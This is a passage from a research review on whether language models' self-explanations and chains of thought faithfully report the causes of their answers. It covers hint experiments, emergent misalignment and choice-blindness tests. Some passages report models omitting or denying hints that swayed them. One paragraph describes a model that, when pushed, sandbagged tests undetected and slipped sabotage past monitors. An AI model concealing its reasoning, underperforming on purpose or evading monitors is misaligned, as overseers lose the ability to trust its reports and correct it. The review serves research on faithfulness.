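Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models a second time, on examples of correct reports for 50 of the characters, and tested them on the other 50. They repeated this with the halves swapped and averaged the results. The correlations rose from .54 to .74 for GPT-4o and from .50 to .75 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about .80.

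They also tested the models on 100 new characters making new kinds of choices, such as which of two cereals to buy. The models had no implanted weights for these choices, so they used whatever preferences they already had. Training on reports raised the correlations from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70.

This result is more useful for understanding ordinary dispositions, but harder to interpret. A model cannot guess random weights from common sense, whereas its existing ideas about cereal probably resemble most people's. It could report those ideas fairly well by describing what people want, and the training may have taught it to express that knowledge on the right scale. Both tasks also involve weighing attributes, so the result does not show that the training would help a model explain why it abandoned a correct answer.

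### One adapter or one vector is enough

Bozoukov and colleagues wanted to know how small a change to a model could produce both the behaviour and the self-description. They used LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that leave the original ones fixed. A layer normally multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, W. With an adapter, it computes

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x,

where A and B are the added weights, r is the adapter's rank and α sets its strength. When the rank is 1, A reduces the whole input to a single number, and that number determines how far the adapter pushes the layer's output in the one direction given by B. A steering vector is simpler still, because it adds the same push every time whatever the input.

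The table gives the share of answers that Bozoukov and colleagues classified as self-aware:

| Change to the model | Gambles | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger adapter in every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Steering vector extracted from an adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Steering vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

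The smallest changes did about as well as the larger adapter on gambles and code, and somewhat worse on the word game. The rank-1 figures come from whichever layer worked best for each behaviour, so they may slightly overstate performance.

Bozoukov and colleagues found no general direction for self-awareness. The vectors for gambling and insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and when the researchers used one behaviour's vector while asking about the other, only 10–22% of answers counted as self-aware. Each vector seems to add a particular tendency, which the model's answers then reflect, rather than a general ability to describe itself.

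Wang and colleagues had already studied the gambling case, and their results suggest why such a small change is enough. Their adapter pushed the activations in almost the same direction whether the model was reading one of its training examples or a description of the Battle of Trafalgar. For a model trained to play safe, the words most closely associated with this direction included "cautious" and "lowering". They propose that the original model already represents the general concept of risk and uses it in many tasks, so fine-tuning only has to push the model towards that concept to affect both what it chooses and what it says about itself.

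### Whether the description depends on the behaviour

A model might therefore call itself risk-seeking without using any information about how it makes choices. Betley and colleagues acknowledged that the behaviour and the description could be "two different effects of the same training data". In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this problem causal bypassing. Training causes the model to give an accurate self-report, but the state the report describes plays no part in producing it. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this could explain their own results, since training on choices might also have given the models a tendency to state the right weights.

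The steering vectors make this explanation plausible, because a constant push towards the concept of risk could make "risk" a more likely answer to almost any question about preferences, whoever the question is about. Researchers could test for this with the generic-subject control, by asking the same model whether AI systems in general are risk-seeking.

However, a report can be faithful even when it shares a cause with the choice it describes. If the push towards risk alters activations that make the model gamble, and its answer depends on those same activations, then the answer depends on the state it describes. Similarly, the model may have stored the fact that Macbeth wants high ceilings and may use it both to choose condos and to report his weights, in which case the report names a real cause of the choice. Bypassing occurs when the model has learned two separate things, one that guides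 its choices and another that it uses to answer questions about them.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own internal states as such. They call Plunkett and colleagues' experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but object that retrieving a stored fact is not the same as monitoring a decision. They also point out that an outsider who can sample the model's choices can estimate the weights behind them, as the experimenters did, so the model has an advantage only over someone who sees a single conversation. These are good reasons not to call the result introspection in the strong sense, but a stated reason can be faithful without meeting that standard.

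#### Separating the two

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with random weights on Qwen3 models and found that the models' choices and their reports did not improve together. This is evidence against the simplest version of the bypassing explanation, in which learning a behaviour automatically brings a matching description with it. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices already correlated .82 with the target weights, but its reports correlated only about .25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations were .92 and .83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately. In two of them, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, which the researchers cannot explain.

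So a model can learn a preference well without being able to state it. The delay does not show that the later reports depend on the decision process, because the model could have learned a separate description later in training. The delay may also be specific to Qwen3, since a Gemma 4 model of similar size learned to report accurately without the delay. Atkinson and colleagues then tested whether choices and reports use the same added weights, which requires measurements inside the network.

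Researchers can also change a behaviour and then change it back. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Narrow training like this can make a model harmful much more widely, which is called emergent misalignment. They then retrained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they scored the models' responses to provocative prompts and asked the models to rate themselves, for instance as good or evil. In one indirect method, they had the model answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait.

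On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the trivia models rose from 0.07 to 0.71 and fell to 0.43 after retraining. Their self-ratings rose from about 0.04 to 0.62 and fell to 0.14. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that self-ratings track how harmful a model is, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.79 across all 15 models. But retraining reduced the self-ratings more than the harm. The largest trivia model became nearly harmless again, while the two smaller ones still behaved harmfully after their self-ratings had dropped.

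We would expect this gap if retraining changed the model's self-description partly independently of its behaviour. The scoring may also explain some of the gap, because the researchers counted only the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt, whereas a self-rating may reflect typical behaviour. The high ratings before retraining are also ambiguous, because a model that has become hostile on many subjects may call itself evil as part of that general hostility, not because it has recognised its own disposition.

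Morris and Plunkett argue that a decisive test has to change a model's internal state in a way that could plausibly produce the right report only through that state. They knew of only one experiment that met this standard, in which a researcher inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked whether it noticed. After a reader objected, they added that even this experiment might not meet it. Whether a report depends on the internal state matters in practice because no training can give a model stored facts about its behaviour in every situation. A model that has merely learned to say "I am risk-seeking" may keep saying so in a setting where it has become cautious.

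### From implanted dispositions to ordinary ones

"I am risk-seeking" describes a tendency, but it doesn't explain why the model took a particular gamble or why it prefers gambles at all. In these experiments, it prefers them because researchers trained it to. Attribute weights come closer to a reason, since "mostly the ceiling height" could be a true answer to "why this condo?". But the researchers estimate the weights from the model's choices. As with the two English grammars, an accurate report therefore shows only that the model can state a rule that fits its behaviour, not that the network adds up weighted attributes when it chooses.

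Implanted dispositions may also be unusually easy to name. Researchers pick tendencies that have a common name and train them with hundreds or thousands of consistent examples. This encourages the model to rely on a single component for all the examples, which Davies required for tacit knowledge. A habit of giving way that emerged from years of mixed training data and ratings may have no such component and no convenient name. The successes here are therefore compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models describe their ordinary tendencies in generic terms. The opposite problem arises when researchers train a model to deny its implanted behaviour, since it may then fail to report something it could otherwise describe.

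There is some direct evidence that risk-taking and talk about risk are less closely connected in models not trained to gamble. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied steering vectors to four open chat models. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people often changed the models' questionnaire answers but did not reliably change their choices in two gambling games. Vectors built from the models' own choices in a game changed how the models played but had little effect on their questionnaire answers.

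Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on risky choices may strengthen a link that is weak to begin with. Their results may also differ from Wang and colleagues' because the two teams used different ranges of examples. Wang and colleagues trained their vector on gambles in many scenarios, so it had to capture something like risk in general. Each of Kocielnik and colleagues' choice-based vectors came from one game, so it could have captured just a tendency to turn over more cards or keep inflating a balloon. Each vector had almost no effect on the other game.

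## Tests that change the input to see whether the stated reason mattered

Researchers who implant a disposition know the right explanation because they chose it. With an ordinary model, they can learn part of the explanation from a counterfactual test, in which they change one feature of the input and see whether the model's answer changes. In the Jupiter conversation, they could keep the user's objection but delete the remark that Mercury is the smallest planet. If the model now sticks to Jupiter, the remark mattered, and an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete. If the model still switches to Mercury, the remark wasn't necessary, which counts against an explanation that gives it as the reason. This second result isn't conclusive, because the model may have had two reasons that were each enough, in which case removing either one would change nothing.

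The test shows which parts of the input an answer depends on, but not how the network used them. It requires only running the model, so outsiders can use it on closed commercial systems.

### Hint experiments

In a hint experiment, researchers add a cue that favours one answer to a question, then check whether the model's chain of thought mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did the first influential experiments of this kind in 2023. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice example questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% when that letter was wrong. Their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers. The shoppers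 who preferred the right-most stockings also left position out of their explanations, but here the experimenters could give the same model the same question without the pattern.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues extended the method to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models sometimes wrote that they saw no hints in the question while using one.

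A low disclosure rate is evidence that chains of thought leave out real causes. Barez and colleagues point out that a high rate proves less, because a model can acknowledge the hint and still write other steps that had no effect on its answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) questions the low rates too, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint in favour of option C leads a model to examine C first, and the model finds a good argument for C and relies on it. Its chain of thought would then give one real cause of the answer and omit another. This is a reasonable defence if faithfulness is a matter of degree, but a user still couldn't learn from that chain of thought whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

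### Disclosure in 2026

More recent models generally disclose more, though the figures depend heavily on how researchers count. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 exam questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option, and Young counted it as influential only if the model switched to that option. The models switched 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used had almost no relationship with how often it acknowledged the hint.

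Young scored the chains of thought in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched for typical phrases such as "the professor believes", and a panel of three models judged the chains where it found none.

| Hint | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
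| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ by more than 40 points on the professor hint, which is the closest to the Jupiter case. A likely reason is that models often mention the professor without writing that they are following him. Whether such a mention counts as disclosure depends on what the reader needs, since it would alert them to a possible influence but not tell them that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

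By Claude Sonnet 4's assessment, models disclosed social pressure less often than rule-breaking. Young also cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Models may mention a hint mainly when it is objectionable, which would make them least likely to disclose the influences that seem most innocent.

The rise in DeepSeek-R1's rate from 39% to 74.8% doesn't show that the model has become more open. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance, which would make the models look less open than they are.

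The difference between the reasoning text and the final answer is larger than most of the differences between models. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. But the prompt only told them to select an answer, so they had little reason to mention the hint. If a user later asked why the model chose that option, it would write a new explanation, and these experiments do not measure whether that would mention the hint.

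There is less evidence about the newest closed models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra has more control over what it writes in it and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

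These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can conceal but don't measure how often it omits a cause without being asked to. OpenAI does not give a disclosure rate for hints, so Astra can't be compared directly with Young's models.

### Comparing mentions with effects

A disclosure rate covers only the cases in which the cue changed the answer, so a model could score 100% by repeating its entire input in every explanation. Those explanations would mention every cue but would not show which parts of the input mattered.

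Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, close this loophole by also counting the cases in which the cue made no difference. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, ran the model again and recorded whether its answer changed and whether its new explanation contained the inserted word. In one question, Qwen2.5-72B had to decide whether a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building implied that the man was outdoors. It gave this conclusion a probability of 0.2%. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the probability rose to 93.8%. The model explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and did not mention the building. The explanation is plausible, so nobody could have faulted it without running both versions.

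The phi measure is the correlation between whether the cue changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions the cue, calculated over many such pairs of inputs. In an invented example with 200 pairs, the cue changes the answer in 60. The explanation mentions the cue in 30 of those 60 and in 20 of the other 140.

| | Explanation mentions the cue | Explanation does not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
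| Cue changes the answer | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Cue does not change the answer | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

To calculate phi, we multiply the two cells where mention and effect agree, subtract the product of the two where they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

φ = (30 × 120 − 30 × 20) / √(60 × 140 × 50 × 150) = 3,000 / 7,937 ≈ 0.38

This model's disclosure rate is 50%. If it instead mentioned the cue 95% of the time whether or not the cue mattered, its disclosure rate would rise to 95%, but phi would fall to zero. It would mention the cue in 57 of the 60 pairs where the cue mattered and 133 of the 140 where it didn't, so the numerator of phi would be 57 × 7 − 3 × 133 = 0. If it always mentioned the cue, phi would be undefined, because a correlation requires both quantities to vary. A model can therefore get a positive phi only by mentioning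 the cue more often when it matters.

Phi has its own weakness, because it depends on how often the cue changes the answer. If the cue changed the answer in only 4 of the 200 pairs, and the model mentioned it at the same rates as before (2 of the 4, and 28 of the other 196), phi would drop to 0.14. Siegel and colleagues found a rate this low on one of their three datasets, where only 1.4% of the inserted words changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. When effects are this rare, phi mostly penalises unnecessary mentions, so short explanations score better than thorough ones.

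They therefore propose a second score, F-AUROC. They ask for explanations of different lengths and, for each length, plot how often the explanations mention a cue that mattered against how often they mention one that did not. The area under the curve is 0.5 if the explanations carry no information and 1 if they are perfect. With one length of explanation, the invented model would score 0.68 in both versions of the example.

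Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models, and the larger and more capable ones were more faithful on every measure. Some of the explanations came after the answer, which makes the results more relevant than most hint experiments to a user who asks "why?" But the tasks were everyday common-sense questions, where the convincing explanation is usually also the true one. Siegel and colleagues warn that such tests could overstate how faithful models are about decisions that people would disapprove of. The scoring is also generous, because it counts a word as mentioned if it appears anywhere in the explanation.

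### Whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model

If an explanation gives the real reasons for a decision, a reader should be able to use it to predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use this idea, called simulatability, to test faithfulness in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that hint experiments stop being informative as models improve, since faithfulness can't be scored when hints no longer change any answers. The open models Young tested still followed between 20% and 45% of the hints on average.

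A typical question in the test describes a patient and asks whether the patient has heart disease. The model answers and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, is given the question and the answer and predicts the first model's answer about a slightly different patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The simulatability gain is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it.

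A gain of six points is more impressive when the predictor was already doing well, because there were fewer errors left to correct. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%, because they have closed 30% of the gap between its original accuracy and perfect prediction. A score of 100% means the explanations make the model entirely predictable, zero means they don't help, and a negative score means they mislead the predictor.

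Mayne and colleagues used seven datasets, including medical records, data on employees and moral dilemmas about driverless cars. They took the second case in each pair from the same dataset as the first instead of inventing it, and the two cases differed in at most two features. Eighteen models wrote explanations, and five models, some of which had also written explanations, served as predictors.

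Explanations from all eighteen models improved prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. They helped most with predictions about diabetes (42.8% on average) and least with the moral dilemmas (6.0%). Larger models did better in the open Qwen 3 family and tended to in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the closed models showed no clear trend. Size may therefore matter only up to a fairly modest level of ability, which would also fit Siegel and colleagues' finding, since few of the models they tested were at the frontier.

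#### Explanations by other models

A self-explanation can improve predictions without drawing on self-knowledge. For example, an explanation of why someone with certain symptoms might have heart disease could help a predictor regardless of who wrote it. Mayne and colleagues checked for this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

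| Model family | Normalised gain from self-explanations | Normalised gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and Mayne and colleagues regard this as evidence of privileged access. But the advantage is small. In the table, explanations from any capable model that agreed with the answer provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so these explanations are useful mostly because they draw on general knowledge of why one might give that answer.

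Some models could have drawn the remaining tenth from their own chains of thought, but the Gemma 3 models wrote none and had an advantage too. A model asked to explain its answer might also consider the case afresh and cite whatever influences it most the second time. Its explanation would then fit the model better than an outsider's would, without reporting anything about the original computation. The explanation could still be faithful, since the same weights would probably treat the case the same way twice. One could test this by giving a fresh copy of the model the question and the answer and asking it to explain why another system answered that way.

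Blandfort and Pawar found no such advantage when models predicted how often they would do something, but an explanation of a single case only has to cover a few cases that differ from it in one or two details.

### Useful on average, wrong about the cause

The simulatability gain is a net figure, so it can be positive even when explanations leave out something important. Imagine a model that diagnoses heart disease mostly from chest pain and age, but in borderline cases also from the patient's sex. Its explanations mention only chest pain and age. Without the explanations, a predictor gets 80 out of 100 neighbouring cases right. With them, it corrects 12 of its mistakes, because the explanations show how much age matters, but it gets 6 new cases wrong, all of them borderline patients whose sex had been changed. Accuracy rises to 86%, a respectable normalised gain of 30%, even though the explanations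 omitted the deciding factor for those borderline patients and made the predictions about them worse.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, contrary to the principle it had stated. The models answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on the same dilemma.

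Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when every predictor that reads it gets the next case wrong. This happened in about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger and closed models, and in 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. The features involved were usually not socially sensitive. In predictions of income, misleading explanations were more common when the second person had a different education or occupation, but not when they had a different race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, and were not concealing a bias. This is a reasonable reading of the averages, but it would not help someone disadvantaged by an answer to a dilemma like the one given to GPT-5.2.

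A more direct way to look for omissions is to measure each factor's effect separately and check whether the explanation mentions the strongest ones. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) does this for concepts, such as a person's sex, that several different words in a question may indicate. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) has models choose their three most important factors from a fixed list, which avoids disputes about what a free-form explanation meant. It tests how necessary each factor is by removing it and checking whether the answer changes, and how sufficient it is by removing the other changeable information and checking whether the answer stays the same. The models' rankings partly agreed with the measured effects, but the three factors they named were not reliably the three strongest on either test.

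### Asking the model what would change its answer

Researchers can also ask the model to change the input itself. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), a model might decide from a résumé whether to recommend a candidate, then be asked to edit the résumé so that it would make the opposite decision. The researchers gave the model the edited résumé in a new session, where it could not see its earlier answer. If its recommendation changed, the model had correctly identified something its decision depended on. The results varied with the model, the type of explanation and the task.

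This comes close to asking the model in the opening example "what would have made you stick with Jupiter?", and the answer is easy to check. But a model can cheat, perhaps unintentionally, by rewriting the whole résumé. That will probably change its recommendation without revealing what it was based on, so the edit should be as small as possible. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne et al., 2025) found that models are unreliable at making such small edits and misjudge which changes would alter their decisions.

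*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten older open models with between one billion and just over 70 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence followed from another. They then tried to edit each text to reverse their own decision. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models' edits also fell more often on the words that human annotators had marked as evidence.

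In one condition, the models first had to identify the main reasons for their decision and then edit those parts of the text. This made the edits smaller and closer to the human annotations, so the explanations would have looked better to a reader, but the edits reversed the decision less often. Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that the reasons reflected the structure of the prompt more than the decision.

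The improvement with size is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a film review will reverse almost any competent reader's verdict, so a model can succeed by knowing how reviews work. A model's edits would have to change its own decisions more often than other models' decisions to show that it knows something about itself. The generic-subject control addresses the same problem for self-predictions.

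### Whether the explanation is enough

All these tests check whether the stated reason made some difference. A stricter test checks whether it fully accounts for the answer. Suppose a model explains a diagnosis by saying that the patient is over 60 and has chest pain. If that is the whole reason, the model should give the same diagnosis to every patient over 60 with chest pain. If it gives that diagnosis to only half of them, something else must also affect its answer.

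Deciding which patients to include is difficult. Age and chest pain might be enough to determine the model's answer for men who smoke but not for patients in general. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, prove that whether an explanation is sufficient can depend on this choice. They have the model read its own explanation and write other inputs that would fit it. These inputs represent the model's own beliefs about the cases the explanation covers. Their score, SCSuff, measures how well the explanation accounts for the model's answers across those inputs. Unlike a hint experiment, this method does not require researchers to guess the hidden influence in advance.

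By this standard, explanations were generally insufficient, and their sufficiency was only weakly related to the model's size or accuracy. This does not contradict the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured, because an explanation can close a third of the gap and still be insufficient. A concise explanation also leaves things out on purpose, as people's explanations do, and you can't tell from a low score whether the missing part was trivial or something important, such as the patient's sex.

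### The case against these measures

Some researchers think that tests of this kind were designed for other systems and do not suit self-explanations. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, make the fullest version of this case, with four main complaints about changing the input:

- Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a changed answer may be mere chance.
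- They are sensitive to trivial details. Removing a comma can alter an answer, so it is hard to say that the feature under study was responsible.
- They can fall back on what they learned in training. A model may continue to label a review as positive after the researchers have deleted every word that expresses an opinion.
- Artificial edits produce unnatural text, which may cause refusals or contain patterns that the model can exploit.

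These problems are real, and the "greyish" building is a fair example of the second. But the third is an odd objection to a test of faithfulness. If a model cites the reviewer's enthusiastic language but gives the same answer when that language is removed, its explanation was probably wrong, and the test is meant to detect such errors. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that the result can be read this way.

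Better experiments can address the other complaints. Mayne and colleagues measured the role of chance by having two models answer every question many times. A predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so chance accounts for less than half of the shortfall. Drawing the second case from real data avoids unnatural text. Sensitivity to wording makes a model harder to predict with or without the explanation, so it cannot easily produce a gain. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave out simulatability, the method that best withstands their criticisms, on the grounds that it is rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

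They also argue that self-explanations are unlikely to be faithful, because a model has no access to the process that produced its answer. This claim is too strong about the architecture, which lets a model draw on stored activations from its earlier processing, though it may not do so.

They propose judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. A doctor, for instance, might weigh a model's explanation as an argument without assuming that it describes how the model reached its diagnosis. This works when the doctor can examine the patient and judge the argument independently, but not when someone wants to know whether to trust the model with the next patient. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

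A more lasting limitation is that nearly all these tests need answers from a short list, such as yes or no, so that researchers can tell whether an answer has changed. Mayne and colleagues call extending them to free-form text an open problem. A tendency to soften criticism or to agree a little too warmly may change a reply's tone without changing any answer these tests would record.

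## Experiments that challenge a model about its choices

A user can challenge a model's choice in three ways. They can ask for a reason ("Why did you say Jupiter?"), which produces an explanation but no way to check it. They can dispute the answer ("I think it's Mercury"), which shows how firmly the model holds it. Or they can misdescribe what the model chose ("You picked Mercury, so what makes it the better answer?", when the model picked Jupiter). This last challenge reveals the most about explanations, because a model that explains a choice it never made cannot be reporting what caused that choice. Psychologists developed versions of these challenges for people before anyone tried them on language models.

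### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the pictures, gave participants the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and otherwise gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

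The design avoids a problem with the stockings experiment, where critics could argue that position had not caused the choices. A reason for preferring the rejected face must be wrong whatever caused the original choice, so the researchers don't need to know the cause.

People also miss reversals of their moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had 160 people in a park rate their agreement with 12 statements. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two statements while leaving the ratings in place, so that someone who had wanted to forbid government surveillance of e-mail now appeared to want to permit it. When asked to explain their ratings, participants immediately noticed 34% of the reversals of general principles and 49% of those on current issues. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Participants noticed more reversals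 when their ratings were extreme, but those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to correct a reversal.

Forgetting the choice does not seem to fully explain choice blindness. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, whose title states its main conclusion, participants detected 40.5% of the manipulations.

But people who miss a swap do not necessarily invent a reason. Wu had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot replies, then sometimes showed them the rejected reply as the one they had selected. They objected in only 9% of 200 such trials. Language models, with manual checks, then sorted the justifications by which reply they described:

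| Justification | Share of the 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Describes the rejected reply | 21.0% |
| Describes the reply that the participant really chose | 34.5% |
| Too vague to match to either reply | 35.5% |
| Points out the swap | 9.0% |

One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. The participant had clearly composed this reason afterwards. But participants more often described the reply they had really chosen, even though it was no longer on the screen, so they still remembered something of their choice. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* found something similar. When people missed a swap, 62% of their responses were consistent with their initial preferences and 20% implied a significant change.

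### Moral dumbfounding

In the late 1990s, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues challenged people's reasons instead of misdescribing their choices. Their best-known story is about a brother and sister who have consensual sex once, using contraception. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* describes how the experimenter rejected each reason that participants gave for condemning it. If they mentioned the risk of deformed children, for example, the experimenter pointed to the contraception. Eventually the participants ran out of reasons. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that moral judgements come from intuition and that people add the reasons later.

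McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Just wrong?* that for almost two decades the evidence for dumbfounding was one unpublished study of 30 people. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) presented the main challenge to it in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*. They offered participants possible reasons based on harm or social norms, and many readily endorsed them. When the researchers excluded those participants, the effect almost disappeared. McHugh and colleagues reply that the exclusion rule was too broad and wrongly removed about half the people it was applied to. With a stricter rule they still find dumbfounding, though perhaps less often than early reports suggested.

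The dispute is about whether participants accept the rebuttals. Refuting a reason works something like a counterfactual test, but if participants privately doubt that contraception is reliable, they still hold the reason, and it may have caused their judgement. A refutation may also show only that the reason was bad, and a bad reason can still cause a judgement.

McHugh and colleagues suggest that people become dumbfounded about things they have learned to classify as wrong without ever discussing why. If so, the judgement is a tacit disposition, and the person has no stored reason to report. A language model might acquire a habit in the same way, but it would probably still offer an argument when challenged, because it was trained on many arguments and can nearly always produce one.

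### Telling a model that it chose the other option

Wu also ran the choice blindness experiment on fifteen language models from eight providers. Each model read 200 pairs of chatbot replies, chose the better reply in each pair and explained its choice. In the next message, the user calmly thanked the model for preferring the reply it had rejected and asked what made that reply stronger.

Nine models accepted the false description in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. A control condition with the same wording but the correct choice helped separate the effect of the false description from the effect of being asked again.

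In one example from a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 accepted a false claim about which reply it had chosen. It had preferred reply B because B tried to steer the discussion towards a solution, and had criticised reply A as vague and repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, it said A was better because it directly addressed the request for specific information, while B introduced a confusing tangent. Its original argument for B was still in the conversation. The second explanation reads as well as the first, so a reader who saw only one could not tell that the model could defend the opposite choice equally well.

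The example is not typical, because DeepSeek-V3 objected in the other 99 of the pilot's 100 trials. The model may also have treated the user's message as an invitation to judge the replies again. If so, its new reasons could describe the second judgement, but they would still be wrong as an account of the first.

#### Reading a transcript

The models did much better than the human participants, but their task was easier because they could look back at their answers, whereas the participants had to remember replies that had disappeared. If the conversation contains "Choice: B" and the user says "you preferred A", even a model that took no part in the conversation can spot the mistake. An objection is therefore evidence that a model can read its transcript, not that it remembers why it chose B.

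Wu tested how much the models depended on their written arguments by having them give only a label, such as "B", in their first answer. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six models still detected almost every false description. Wu concludes that some models check the user's claim against the text of their earlier reasoning, while others go back to the original replies.

This summary is fair, but the abstract's figure of over 50% blindness comes from the most striking case. The increase was significant in four of the fifteen models, and one model changed in the opposite direction. Acceptance also does not show that a model missed the mismatch, because it may have noticed and gone along with the user. That would be easier when it had no earlier argument to contradict.

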